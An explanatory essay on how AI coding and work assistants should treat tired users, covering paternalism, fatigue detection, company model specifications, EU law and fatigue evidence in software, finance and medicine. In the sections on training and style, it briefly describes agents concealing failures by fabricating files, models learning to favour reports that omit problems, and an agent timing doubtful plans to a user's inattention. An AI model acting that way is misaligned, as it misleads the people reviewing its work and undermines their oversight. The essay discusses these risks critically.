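A user who sets a limit on her work session in the morning may learn something by evening that she did not know when she set it, for example that the database is leaking customer data. If she can cancel the limit instantly, it is only a reminder, but if she can't cancel it at all, it could do serious damage. A reasonable compromise is a ten-minute wait before the cancellation takes effect, with an immediate override for emergencies. Her consent justifies the limit only if she chose it, not if her employer chose it for her or the product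 switched it on without asking.

A refusal to continue is much harder to justify when only the user's own interests are at stake. Refusing to help does not force her to do anything, but the philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that it can be paternalistic if the reason is that one trusts one's own judgement over another person's about her own affairs. An assistant that stopped because it judged that stopping was good for the user would be refusing for that reason, unlike a colleague who goes home at midnight for his own sake.

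Feinberg's rule would allow the refusal only if her choice were substantially involuntary, and a detector with a predictive value of 21% cannot establish that. But the rule would allow a short pause to check, for example by asking how many records she expects to delete. If she answers correctly, the product should let her continue.

Adding a step to protect a patient or client is not paternalism, because its purpose is to prevent harm to someone other than the user. Mill wrote that nobody should be punished merely for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Similarly, when a tired developer is about to delete customer records, the customers have not agreed to bear the risk of her being tired. Her employer can require a second reviewer for the same reason a hospital can require a second nurse to check a dangerous drug.

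One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the friction would still be justified if a mistake could not hurt the user. It would be for the customer records. If she were deleting photographs from her own computer, the same friction would be paternalism, though a brief confirmation would be mild enough that few people would object.

Friction meant to protect others is justified only if it reduces the harm and burdens users no more than the harm warrants. Companies may be tempted to describe any slow or careless work as harm to others. Mill limited his principle to definite damage, or a definite risk of it, and a company should likewise identify the people at risk and the action that endangers them. It can then apply the friction to everyone who takes that action, without judging whether they are tired.

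### Do tired people know they are impaired?

The best argument for intervening is that tired people can be poor judges of their own condition. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment on sleep loss with 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went without sleep for three nights. The researchers repeatedly tested their attention, memory and mental arithmetic during the day.

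Among participants who slept four or six hours a night, performance kept getting worse throughout the two weeks. By the end, their deficits were as large as those after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of sleepiness rose in the first few days and then barely changed, so they were largely unaware of how impaired they were. Someone who has slept six hours a night for two weeks may sincerely report that she has got used to it while her performance is still declining.

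The experiment was on accumulated sleep loss, which is different from six hours of concentration after a good night's sleep. Participants in the sleep study by Rivas-Vidal and colleagues showed almost the opposite pattern, feeling sleepier but performing about as well. The study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to the developer's situation. Its participants were usually confident in their work even when they had missed a defect.

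In AFP's *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023), the ETH Zurich team behind the typing and mouse detector makes a similar argument about stress, saying that people often don't notice their physical and mental resources running down "until it's too late". That is a reason to offer people a measurement, but the team's study could not test the claim because the measure it tried to predict was participants' own ratings of their stress.

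These findings weaken Mill's assumption that the user knows best, but they do not justify overriding her. That would require the assistant's estimate of her fatigue to be more accurate than her own, and no study described so far has compared the two. An assistant can avoid the need for that comparison by giving her information she lacks and letting her decide what it means. For example, it could tell her, "You approved the last 40 commands in under two seconds each," which she may not have noticed.

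The main argument against stronger interventions is that fatigue detection makes errors. A user wrongly flagged as tired loses time and may feel insulted. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has objected that nudging can offend people's dignity by treating them as poor choosers for someone else to manage. A product that tells a competent adult she is too tired to make a decision treats her this way openly, and she usually cannot prove it wrong.

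False alarms would also be more common for some groups, such as people with disabilities and night-shift workers. A single false alarm is a nuisance, but an assistant that repeatedly told the same people they were unfit to work would be treating them unfairly, even if its average false-alarm rate across all users were low.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. The constitution asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and work, and to consider her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In its example, a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, and Claude might notice the stress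 and consider whether to address it.

Askell and colleagues admit that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult. They describe several faults that a badly designed fatigue feature would have, including condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, preachy wording, and checking in more than necessary during simple tasks. But they also do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked. This fits the distinction between the developer's working hours, which are largely her own business, and the customers' records.

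Anthropic's honesty standard also means that Claude should not express more confidence than its evidence supports. If the developer writes, "I've been up since five and can't think straight", Claude can reasonably mention her tiredness when it explains what the next command will delete. If she has only started typing shorter messages, "You seem exhausted" would overstate what Claude knows. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and the unprompted advice to go to sleep was probably an example.

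OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, aimed to maximise users' autonomy and made many of its instructions easy to override to avoid paternalism. It also required an assistant working on its own to stay within the agreed scope of a task, even if going further seemed best for the user. That rule would forbid an assistant from secretly postponing a deletion because it thought the user was tired. OpenAI also warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything.

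The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which would cover the customers as well as the developer.

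OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses decisions that people might later regret. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". In the passage's example of an angry email, the model can help the user reconsider before she sends it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has already made.

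This is close to Mill's position on the merely dangerous bridge, but it gives less guidance when the person's ability to reflect is in doubt. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and not teaching the model what to do in difficult cases. A tired user who insists on an irreversible action would be a good test.

The new Spec also lets users override the previously fixed rule that the model should limit and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change still illustrates a problem with relying on instructions alone, because a tired developer who writes "stop asking and delete them" may be waiving the protection when she most needs it.

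Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Both companies' documents are therefore evidence of what the companies intend, and a product team would still have to test how the models treat tired users.

### Fatigue scores in the hands of employers

An employer could have good reasons to want fatigue data, such as finding out whether a team's shifts are too long or one person is supervising too many agents. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that data collected to support careful review could end up in performance evaluations. A manager might use a high fatigue score to deny someone a promotion or to choose whom to dismiss.

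False alarms become more harmful when a manager adds them up. In the earlier example, people using an adapted keyboard had a 40% false-alarm rate, compared with about 1% for everyone else. With one check a day over 220 working days, one of these users would get about 88 false alarms in a year, and a colleague with a standard keyboard would get about two. A manager comparing their annual totals could easily mistake a flaw in the detector for a lasting problem with the employee.

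Using the scores in appraisals would also make them less accurate, because people would try to look alert or take difficult work to another tool. The employer would then see reassuring scores while the workplace became less safe. The ETH Zurich researchers told AFP that they wanted to help workers spot stress early and did not want to create a monitoring tool for companies, but their intention does not bind a company that later builds a product on the same method.

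Asking employees to consent does not solve the problem if refusing could hurt their careers. Meaningful consent would require the employer to explain what the software measures, who will see the results and how long the employer will keep them, and to let employees refuse or withdraw without penalty. Few of the employees Banholzer and colleagues invited agreed to have their mouse movements recorded, so nearly universal consent to a workplace feature would raise the question of whether employees gave it freely.

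The safest arrangement is to calculate the fatigue estimate on the user's device, show it only to her and delete it when the session ends. An employer that wants to improve schedules can usually work from hours, shift times and the number of approvals per person. If it also needs fatigue estimates, it should receive only averages for groups large enough to hide individuals. When a product holds a dangerous command for a second review, the second reviewer needs to know what the command will do but does not need the first reviewer's fatigue score.

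Assistants that remember past conversations can also reveal information without producing any score. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives an example connected with the new Model Spec. If a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, it should not mention the pregnancy she confided in another conversation. Similarly, if the developer tells an assistant about a sleepless night, the assistant should not mention it in a handover note for her team.

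### What vendors gain from longer or shorter sessions

A vendor earns more when people keep working if it charges for each unit of text its model processes, but saves money when they stop if it charges a flat monthly fee. The same vendor may offer both kinds of plan, so showing more or fewer break reminders would not prove that it was acting in users' interests. If it kept secret what triggers the reminders, it would also find it hard to refute suspicions such as the unsupported claim that Claude told people to sleep to save computing power.

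Both companies have said they do not want to maximise use for its own sake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accompanies a commitment to put users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time spent in its products that does not help them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, through the value people get from the relationship.

Outsiders could check such commitments if vendors published what triggers a reminder, how often people stop after seeing one, and whether their later work improves. Vendors should report these figures separately for flat-rate and pay-per-use customers. If reminders were much more common on plans where long sessions cost the vendor money, the vendor would have to explain why.

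### Training on tired approvals

Tired users could also affect how future models behave. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and they may count an approved action as a success. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a loop. A tired user accepts a fluent explanation without checking it, the company records the approval as evidence of good work, and training makes similar explanations more likely. The next version is then easier to approve without thinking, even if nobody at the company intended this.

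A small calculation shows how the preference could reverse. Suppose an assistant can write a careful report that mentions an unresolved problem, or a smooth one that leaves it out. Rested users approve 90% of the careful reports and 85% of the smooth ones, because they sometimes notice the omission. Tired users approve 80% of the careful reports, which take effort to read, and 97% of the smooth ones. If *f* is the share of feedback that comes from tired users, the smooth report wins more approvals when

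0.85 + 0.12*f* > 0.90 − 0.10*f*,

which means when *f* is above about 23%. These percentages are invented, but they show that most users need not be tired for training to favour the worse report.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the more troubling possibility that a model could learn which failures people are likely to notice. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. An agent that could predict when its user would stop checking might wait until then to present a doubtful plan. This scenario goes well beyond the evidence on fatigue, since the cited research did not test whether agents time their deception to a user's tiredness.

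The evidence for the milder loop is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred flattering models, or gave favourable ratings to conversations that left them with a less accurate view of reality. Neither finding depends on users being tired. Companies are also relying more on feedback from other AI models, which could weaken the loop by making users' approval matter less. However, models trained on past human preferences might pass on the same bias.

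A company can reduce the risk without measuring anyone's fatigue. It could exclude approvals that came faster than a person could have read the text, and judge the rest by later results, such as whether the code worked or someone had to reverse the change. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that preference-based training can support oversight only if the company audits approvals against an independent measure of how well people reviewed.

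### Does the assistant's style change as users tire?

Mitchell and colleagues propose a check that they call "style-fatigue covariance" analysis. It tracks whether an assistant's output becomes more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser as signs of user fatigue increase. They do not give a formula, but the ordinary statistical one would work. For each of *n* answers, let *F* be a measure of fatigue and *S* a measure of style, such as the number of stated uncertainties per 100 words. The covariance is

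Cov(*F*, *S*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − mean of *F*)(*S*ᵢ − mean of *S*).

A negative result would mean that the assistant mentions fewer uncertainties when users show more signs of fatigue. That would be a warning sign, but not proof that it had learned to exploit tired users. People may leave routine tasks until the end of the day, and routine tasks involve fewer uncertainties. Dense answers might also have caused the fatigue.

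A controlled test would be more informative. Researchers could give a model the same task and evidence after two versions of a conversation, one in which the user asks detailed questions and one in which the user gives short, careless replies. If the model leaves out more risks after the careless replies, differences in the task cannot explain it. Researchers could then run the test on the model from before and after it was trained on user approvals, which would show whether that training was responsible.

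The test also has to separate help from flattery. Shorter answers may be what a tired user needs, provided they keep the facts that make them easy to check. Researchers should therefore measure whether answers keep each important fact, as well as their length and tone.

### The law in December 2026

European law focuses on what employers may infer about workers and how they may use those inferences. The laws in California and New York require companion chatbots to give users reminders.

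| Rule | Who is covered | Main effect | In force or applying from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | People at work or in education | Bans most inference of emotions from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk employment systems | Workers whom AI monitors, evaluates or assigns tasks on the basis of their behaviour | Requires notice, human oversight and records | 2 December 2027 |
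| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whose personal data an organisation processes | Limits collection and reuse, with stricter rules for health data | 25 May 2018 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion-chatbot users whom the operator knows to be minors | Requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | AI-companion users of any age | Requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human | 5 November 2025 |

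The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, even with the worker's consent, except for medical or safety reasons. However, recital 18, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as emotion. Its example is systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, which is consistent with the EU's requirement for drowsiness warnings in cars.

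A detector that estimates only whether the developer is sleepy therefore seems to fall outside the ban. This is less certain for a detector of mental fatigue, because the recital describes fatigue as a physical state and does not separate mental fatigue from sleepiness. In addition, a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create an exemption by itself. A product that adds labels such as "frustrated" or "disengaged" is more likely to fall under the ban, because those labels are much closer to emotions.

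The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work as covering inferences from biometric data, which includes the way someone types as well as her face or voice. Inferring emotion from the wording of a message falls outside the ban. Inferring a worker's mood could therefore be illegal if it is based on her keystrokes but not if it is based on her text, although the second may be just as intrusive.

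Under the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. A system for detecting burnout is one of their examples of what remains prohibited, so an employer can't make an emotion detector lawful by calling it a wellbeing tool. The choice of data could decide a case. Cisco's "burnout" score, for example, draws on call transcripts, though its legal position would depend on what else the model uses.

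A lawful fatigue detector can still count as high-risk. That category includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. It may not include a reminder that only the developer sees. It probably would include a dashboard for her manager, or software that automatically moved her to another task because her reviews had become too fast.

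Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. National law can apply sooner. German works councils, for example, already have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

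In the meantime, the GDPR requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and generally prevents an organisation from reusing the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. An employer that collected typing data to suggest breaks would find it very hard to justify using the data in an appraisal. The employer should also carry out a formal impact assessment before any systematic monitoring likely to put workers' rights at high risk.

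Stricter rules apply to data that reveal something about a person's health. A note that someone felt tired one afternoon may not qualify, but months of fatigue scores that point to a sleep disorder probably would. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can be specially protected even if it reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. That ruling matters for typing data, which researchers have used to help detect Parkinson's disease.

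An organisation may process health data only under specific conditions, such as when the person explicitly consents, when employment law requires it, or when occupational medicine needs it. European data protection authorities have long doubted that employees can consent freely, because of the employer's power over them. An employer with a real safety need would usually do better to rely on a specific legal duty and let an occupational health service handle individual results.

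California's and New York's companion chatbot laws do not require a developer's coding assistant to detect fatigue or suggest breaks. California requires break reminders only for users known to be minors, and New York requires reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Both laws also exclude various business and productivity tools. OpenAI's break reminders for adults in ChatGPT therefore go beyond what California requires for companion chatbots.

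## Rules for software, financial and medical work

The law limits what an employer may infer about a tired worker, but teams still have to decide what to do when a developer, a trader or a doctor may be tired. A software team can leave most late-night work alone and check mainly the changes it can't undo. A bank needs fixed limits on large orders, however alert the trader is. Hospitals have run the largest experiments on working hours. In one, shorter shifts came with more errors where each doctor then had more patients.

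### Code committed late at night

A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, recorded with its author and the time. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) studied when programmers introduce bugs by examining 222,332 commits to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 31,098 to PostgreSQL, a database program.

The researchers looked for later commits with the word "fix" in their descriptions, then traced the corrected lines back to the commit that last changed them. By this measure, about a quarter of all commits were buggy. In a sample they checked by hand, 86% to 87% of the commits identified as fixes were fixes, but the method missed more than a quarter of the real fixes.

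Commits between midnight and 4 a.m. were buggier than average, and those between 7 a.m. and noon were less buggy. The overnight excess was not statistically significant between 3 and 4 a.m. in Linux or between midnight and 1 a.m. in PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL commits were also buggier than average between 4 and 8 p.m.

Eyolfson and colleagues claim only a correlation. Someone who commits at 2 a.m. may be rushing to meet a deadline, and the timestamp shows when the work ended but not how long it took. Inexperience does not explain the pattern, which appeared among both newer and more experienced Linux developers. Still, about 30% of commits by developers with less than two years on the project were buggy, compared with 21% for the others. Keeping office hours did not guarantee quality, since developers who seemed to work on Linux as a day job produced slightly more buggy commits than average.

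The PostgreSQL committers' work was closer to approving an assistant's changes. Only 34 people could commit to that project, and other people wrote most of the patches they committed. The late-night excess may therefore reflect poorer reviewing as well as poorer writing, although the researchers only presumed that the committers had reviewed those patches.

Eyolfson, Tan and Lam's follow-up study, *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, added a third project, the Xorg display server, and again found more bugs in changes made after midnight. Differences between days of the week were small and inconsistent, so the study gives little support to banning Friday changes to avoid bugs.

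The team suggests that programming tools could warn developers about late-night commits. Such a warning would be easy to add, but people who regularly work at night would see it most often and soon learn to dismiss it. Running extra automated tests on commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. would use the same finding without relying on a tired person to pay attention.

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) studied sleep loss directly in *Need for Sleep*. They gave 45 computer science students in Italy 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin. Twenty-three of the students had agreed to stay awake the night before. The researchers ran 13 hidden checks on each program. On average, the rested students' programs passed 29% of the checks (about four), and the sleepless students' programs passed 14% (about two).

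The 14% figure excludes eight students whose reaction times cast doubt on whether they had gone without sleep, but including them raises it only to 15%. A bigger weakness is that the students chose their own groups, because the researchers could neither pay them nor require them to lose a night's sleep. The two groups had similar grades and programming experience, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely. The sleepless students also did less in the programming editor and followed the prescribed method less often, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes.

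Losing a whole night's sleep is much harsher than working a sixth hour, and these students were novices who wrote the code themselves. The experiment supports a narrow rule that nobody who has been up all night should change a live system alone. An assistant normally has no information about the user's sleep, so the rule depends on the developer saying she has been up all night and on her team making it easy to hand the job to someone else.

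### Late and long sessions with coding agents

AI tools may be moving some programming into the evening, but the shift looks small. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company and counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from a developer's usual weekday time. After the developers adopted AI, the off-hours share of activity rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between their first and last recorded actions each day grew by about 40 minutes. Both figures overstate the change in working hours, because people who produce more code leave more timestamps.

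The same problem affects a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, out-of-hours commits rose by 19.6%. But developers also merged 27.2% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone approves before they are added to a project. If total commits rose as much as pull requests, the out-of-hours share fell slightly. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared commits directly and found that 37.2% of those involving AI fell outside working hours, against 35.8% of those written by people.

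Individual sessions can still look a lot like those Meiklejohn (2026) describes in *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code*. He worked mostly late at night, sometimes past 2 a.m. He sent 384 messages in six days, with a median response time of 29 seconds, and admits he was barely reading the output. The app was for a group of friends, so his mistakes could do limited damage, and he fixed things as they broke. A fatigue policy that stopped him would have spoiled his week and protected hardly anyone.

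The time of day is also a poor guide to how well a session with a coding agent will go. An unsigned web page, *midnight session analysis (2-5am)*, reports that 60.4% of sessions between 2 and 5 a.m. resolved the task, compared with 43.7% in the evening, even after a correction for sessions with no named user. The page attributes the difference to who works at night, mainly heavy users who resolve about 65% of their tasks at any hour. The evidence is weak, but it illustrates how developers reading a product's logs could mistake a difference between users for an effect of the hour.

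Long sessions can degrade the assistant's performance as well as the user's. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% had lost progress when the assistant's context unexpectedly reset. If results turn bad in the sixth hour, starting a new session may therefore help more than giving the developer a break. In the same survey, 59% considered understanding and reviewing code they had not written very or extremely demanding, so developer fatigue and a degraded session may well occur together.

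The clearest decline in reviewing builds up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

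Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because pull requests were waiting in a queue. If habituation is the cause, a night's sleep won't restore the reviewers' attention. The researchers suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect part of any long run of approvals, which are sensible steps at any time of day.

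The share of code written by the agent also matters. *SWE-chat* (2026) used an automated scanner to count security weaknesses in code from real sessions. Sessions in which the agent wrote all the code introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts in all types of session, so those who left the writing to the agent were still actively involved. Even so, their sessions introduced weaknesses at about four times the rate of sessions in which people wrote all the code, although the kinds of project may have differed. Teams gain more from scanning all agent-written code than from trying to identify tired users.

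### Edits a team can undo and changes it can't

Anthropic used a harm scale for real Claude Code sessions. An action that the user can fully reverse on her own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A software team could use a similar scale to decide where fatigue matters.

For the lowest-risk work, the team should give the developer no more than an optional reminder, which she can turn off. If she edits a test file badly at 2 a.m., the old version is still there, the automated tests may catch the mistake, and a colleague can review the work in the morning before anyone relies on it. She would probably lose an hour of her own time.

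Merging code into the shared project falls in the middle, because the team can still reverse it but other people may already have built on it. The time-of-day evidence justifies a modest rule that code merged between midnight and 4 a.m. must pass the full set of automated tests and wait for a morning review before it reaches customers. Scientific American reports that Google's DevOps research team found heavier use of AI was associated with more frequent rollbacks of changes already in production, which is another reason to review code before release.

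For the highest-risk actions, the safeguards should be the same at every hour. Deleting customer records needs a backup, a check that the developer knows how many records will be deleted, and a second person's approval. A fatigue estimate adds little, because the team would want all three even if the estimate were zero. Tiredness can reasonably change the timing, though. If the deletion isn't urgent and the developer has been working for many hours, the assistant should offer to prepare everything and leave the final step for the morning.

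An assistant should refuse some actions outright, even if a tired user would approve them. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. The classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own hard denies. If one blocked the deletion of live customer data, the developer would have to delete the data deliberately instead of approving the deletion in one second.

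Emergencies need an exception, since systems often fail at night and the engineer on call may have just woken up. The engineer should be able to return to the last working version without extra approval, provided no data is lost, because this is usually the safest thing a groggy person can do. Anything more ambitious should involve a second engineer, so the company has to put one on the rota.

### Analysts and credit officers

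Financial analysts often issue several forecasts of companies' earnings in a day. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2019) found in *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* that accuracy declined as analysts issued more forecasts in a day. Later forecasts were also more likely to stay close to the consensus, repeat the analyst's own previous figure or use a round number. Investors gave less weight to forecasts issued after many others, which suggests they noticed the pattern.

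This is some of the better evidence for decision fatigue, because the sample was large and forecasts can be compared with the earnings companies later report. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* gives the sample size as 386,924 forecasts. Most studies of nurses, judges and doctors had no right answer to compare decisions with.

The main doubt is that analysts can choose which company to deal with first, whereas the nurses in the Swedish study took calls more or less at random. If analysts start with the companies they know best or care about most, later forecasts would be less accurate even if nobody got tired. Days with many forecasts are also likely to have a lot of news, which leaves less time for each forecast.

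An assistant that helps analysts doesn't need to resolve this. It can see that a forecast is the ninth of the day, ends in a zero and matches the analyst's last one. It can then ask whether she meant to leave the figure unchanged, without making any claim about her state of mind. If clients are waiting for a response to new results, she should be able to answer and publish at once. Otherwise, she can leave the remaining companies until the next morning.

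Credit officers at a major bank showed a different pattern, approving fewer applications around midday than early or late in the working day. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 applications from borrowers who were struggling to repay their loans and wanted easier terms. The researchers interpret refusal as the default option, the one that takes least mental effort. They estimate that the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 in one month if officers had approved applications all day at the early-morning rate.

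That comes to about $19 per application, which limits how much the bank should spend on a remedy. The estimate assumes that the extra approvals would have turned out as well as the model predicts. The study did not assign cases to hours at random, so customers who apply or reach an officer at midday may differ from those at other times.

For a fatigue policy, the timing matters more than the exact cost. An alarm based on total hours worked would go off in the late afternoon, when approvals had already recovered. The midday dip fits a need for a lunch break better than it fits a steady decline over the day. These officers refused too much, unlike a careless developer who approves too much, so a product that only slowed down approvals would add to the problem.

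*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) describes an experiment in which some volunteers did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while others watched relaxing videos. Both groups were tested on risky choices before and afterwards, and fatigue made people's choices less stable. This suggests that a bank can't apply a standard correction for fatigue, as it could if its officers all became more cautious by the same amount.

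The bank's best response is to have a second officer reassess a random sample of refused applications without seeing the first decision. If the second officer overturns more midday refusals than morning ones, the bank has evidence that its officers need an earlier break, and it can offer the affected customers a new decision. This costs far less than reviewing every case, and nobody has to record an officer's typing or face.

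### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the quantity field instead of the value field, and created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, reports that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European markets.

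The software showed the trader 711 warning messages in a single pop-up. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the messages at once without reading further. This was an extreme version of the approval prompt. The one fact that mattered, that the order was thousands of times too large, was hard to pick out among hundreds of lines of detail.

The trader's error happened in the morning, on a UK bank holiday, according to *All fingers and thumbs*, a note on the case by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Nothing about that timing suggests that the trader was tired, so even a perfectly accurate fatigue detector might not have raised an alarm.

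The regulators blamed the firm's controls. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) added £33,880,000 for breaches of four rules, including one that requires effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. The firm would have needed a control that stopped the order even if the trader had been exhausted.

Citigroup's mistaken order shows the difference between a soft block, which a user can dismiss, and a hard block, which the user can't. The bank's hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but no control rejected all of it. A hard limit of $1 billion per basket would have done so, while still allowing an order 17 times the size of the intended one. Such a limit works equally well however long the trader has been working, requires no information about the trader and creates no record of fatigue.

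For orders below the hard limit, a bank can add an extra step, like the one suggested for deleting records. The software could ask for the intended total before it shows the calculated one. A trader who enters $58 million and then sees $444 billion will notice the mismatch without reading 711 messages. An AI assistant that prepares orders should show the total first and list minor warnings separately.

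### Errors late in a radiologist's shift

Radiology resembles approval work more closely than most medicine does, because radiologists check one image after another for something that is usually absent. In 2010 Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists look for fractures in X-rays before and after a day of clinical work. Their average accuracy, measured by AUC, fell from 0.885 to 0.852, a real but small decline.

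A much larger 2018 study by Tarek Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million scans that a US company's radiologists had read remotely for hospitals during ordinary work. The hospitals later reported 4,294 major errors, about one in every 680 scans. The errors occurred on average about nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Radiologists also read more scans on shifts with errors, so the effects of shift length and workload are hard to separate. Sleepiness is a third possible cause, because remote services handle many scans at night.

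These findings are compatible with the English study in which experts' cancer detection held up over 200 mammograms. That study covered a couple of hours of self-paced reading, while errors in Hanna's study peaked after ten hours. Together, the studies give no reason to interrupt radiologists after two hours, but some reason to stop giving them new scans after about ten.

In many other medical decisions, it isn't clear which way tired doctors err. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 87,752 emergency patients in which doctors ordered fewer head and abdominal CT scans as a shift went on. In another study, of 848 patients, surgeons were less likely to schedule an operation towards the end of their shift. Nurses on the Scottish helpline, by contrast, sent more callers to be seen. Fewer scans could mean missed injuries or less needless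 radiation, and neither study establishes whether the change in decisions harmed or helped patients. Even the clinical-notes model, which linked fatigue to less productive testing, couldn't be used to count missed heart attacks. An assistant would therefore have no good basis for nudging a tired doctor towards more tests or fewer.

Unlike ward work, radiology leaves an image that a rested colleague can read again. Many hospitals already have a daytime radiologist confirm overnight reports. A doubtful reading is therefore a little like an edit that a team can undo, as long as no surgeon acts on it before morning.

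### Why shorter shifts did not reliably make patients safer

American hospitals have tested whether limiting doctors' hours protects patients from mistakes caused by fatigue. The tests involved residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. Since 2003 national rules have limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week, and between 2011 and 2017 first-year residents could work no more than 16 hours at a stretch. Three large randomised trials compared different limits.

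| Trial | Where | Comparison | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST, 2016 | 117 surgical training programmes | Standard limits on shift length against flexible ones | Death or serious complications: 9.0% with standard limits, 9.1% with flexible ones |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | 63 internal medicine programmes | Standard limits on shift length against flexible ones | Deaths within 30 days: 12.2% with standard limits, 12.5% with flexible ones |
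| Intensive-care trial, 2020 | Six children's intensive care units | Shifts of 16 hours at most against shifts of 24 hours or more | Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days: 97.1 with short shifts, 79.0 with long ones |

The first two trials compared schedules with roughly the same number of hours. Programmes with flexible rules could schedule longer shifts and shorter gaps between them, but had to keep to 80 hours a week. In iCOMPARE, first-year residents slept an average of 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 hours under standard ones, and patients could hardly benefit much from that 11-minute difference.

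Deaths and complications are also insensitive measures of residents' performance, because senior doctors, nurses and pharmacists catch many of their mistakes before they reach the patient. FIRST and iCOMPARE are good evidence that allowing longer shifts within an 80-hour week did not make patients much worse off, but we can learn little from them about whether a particular resident makes worse decisions in her twentieth hour.

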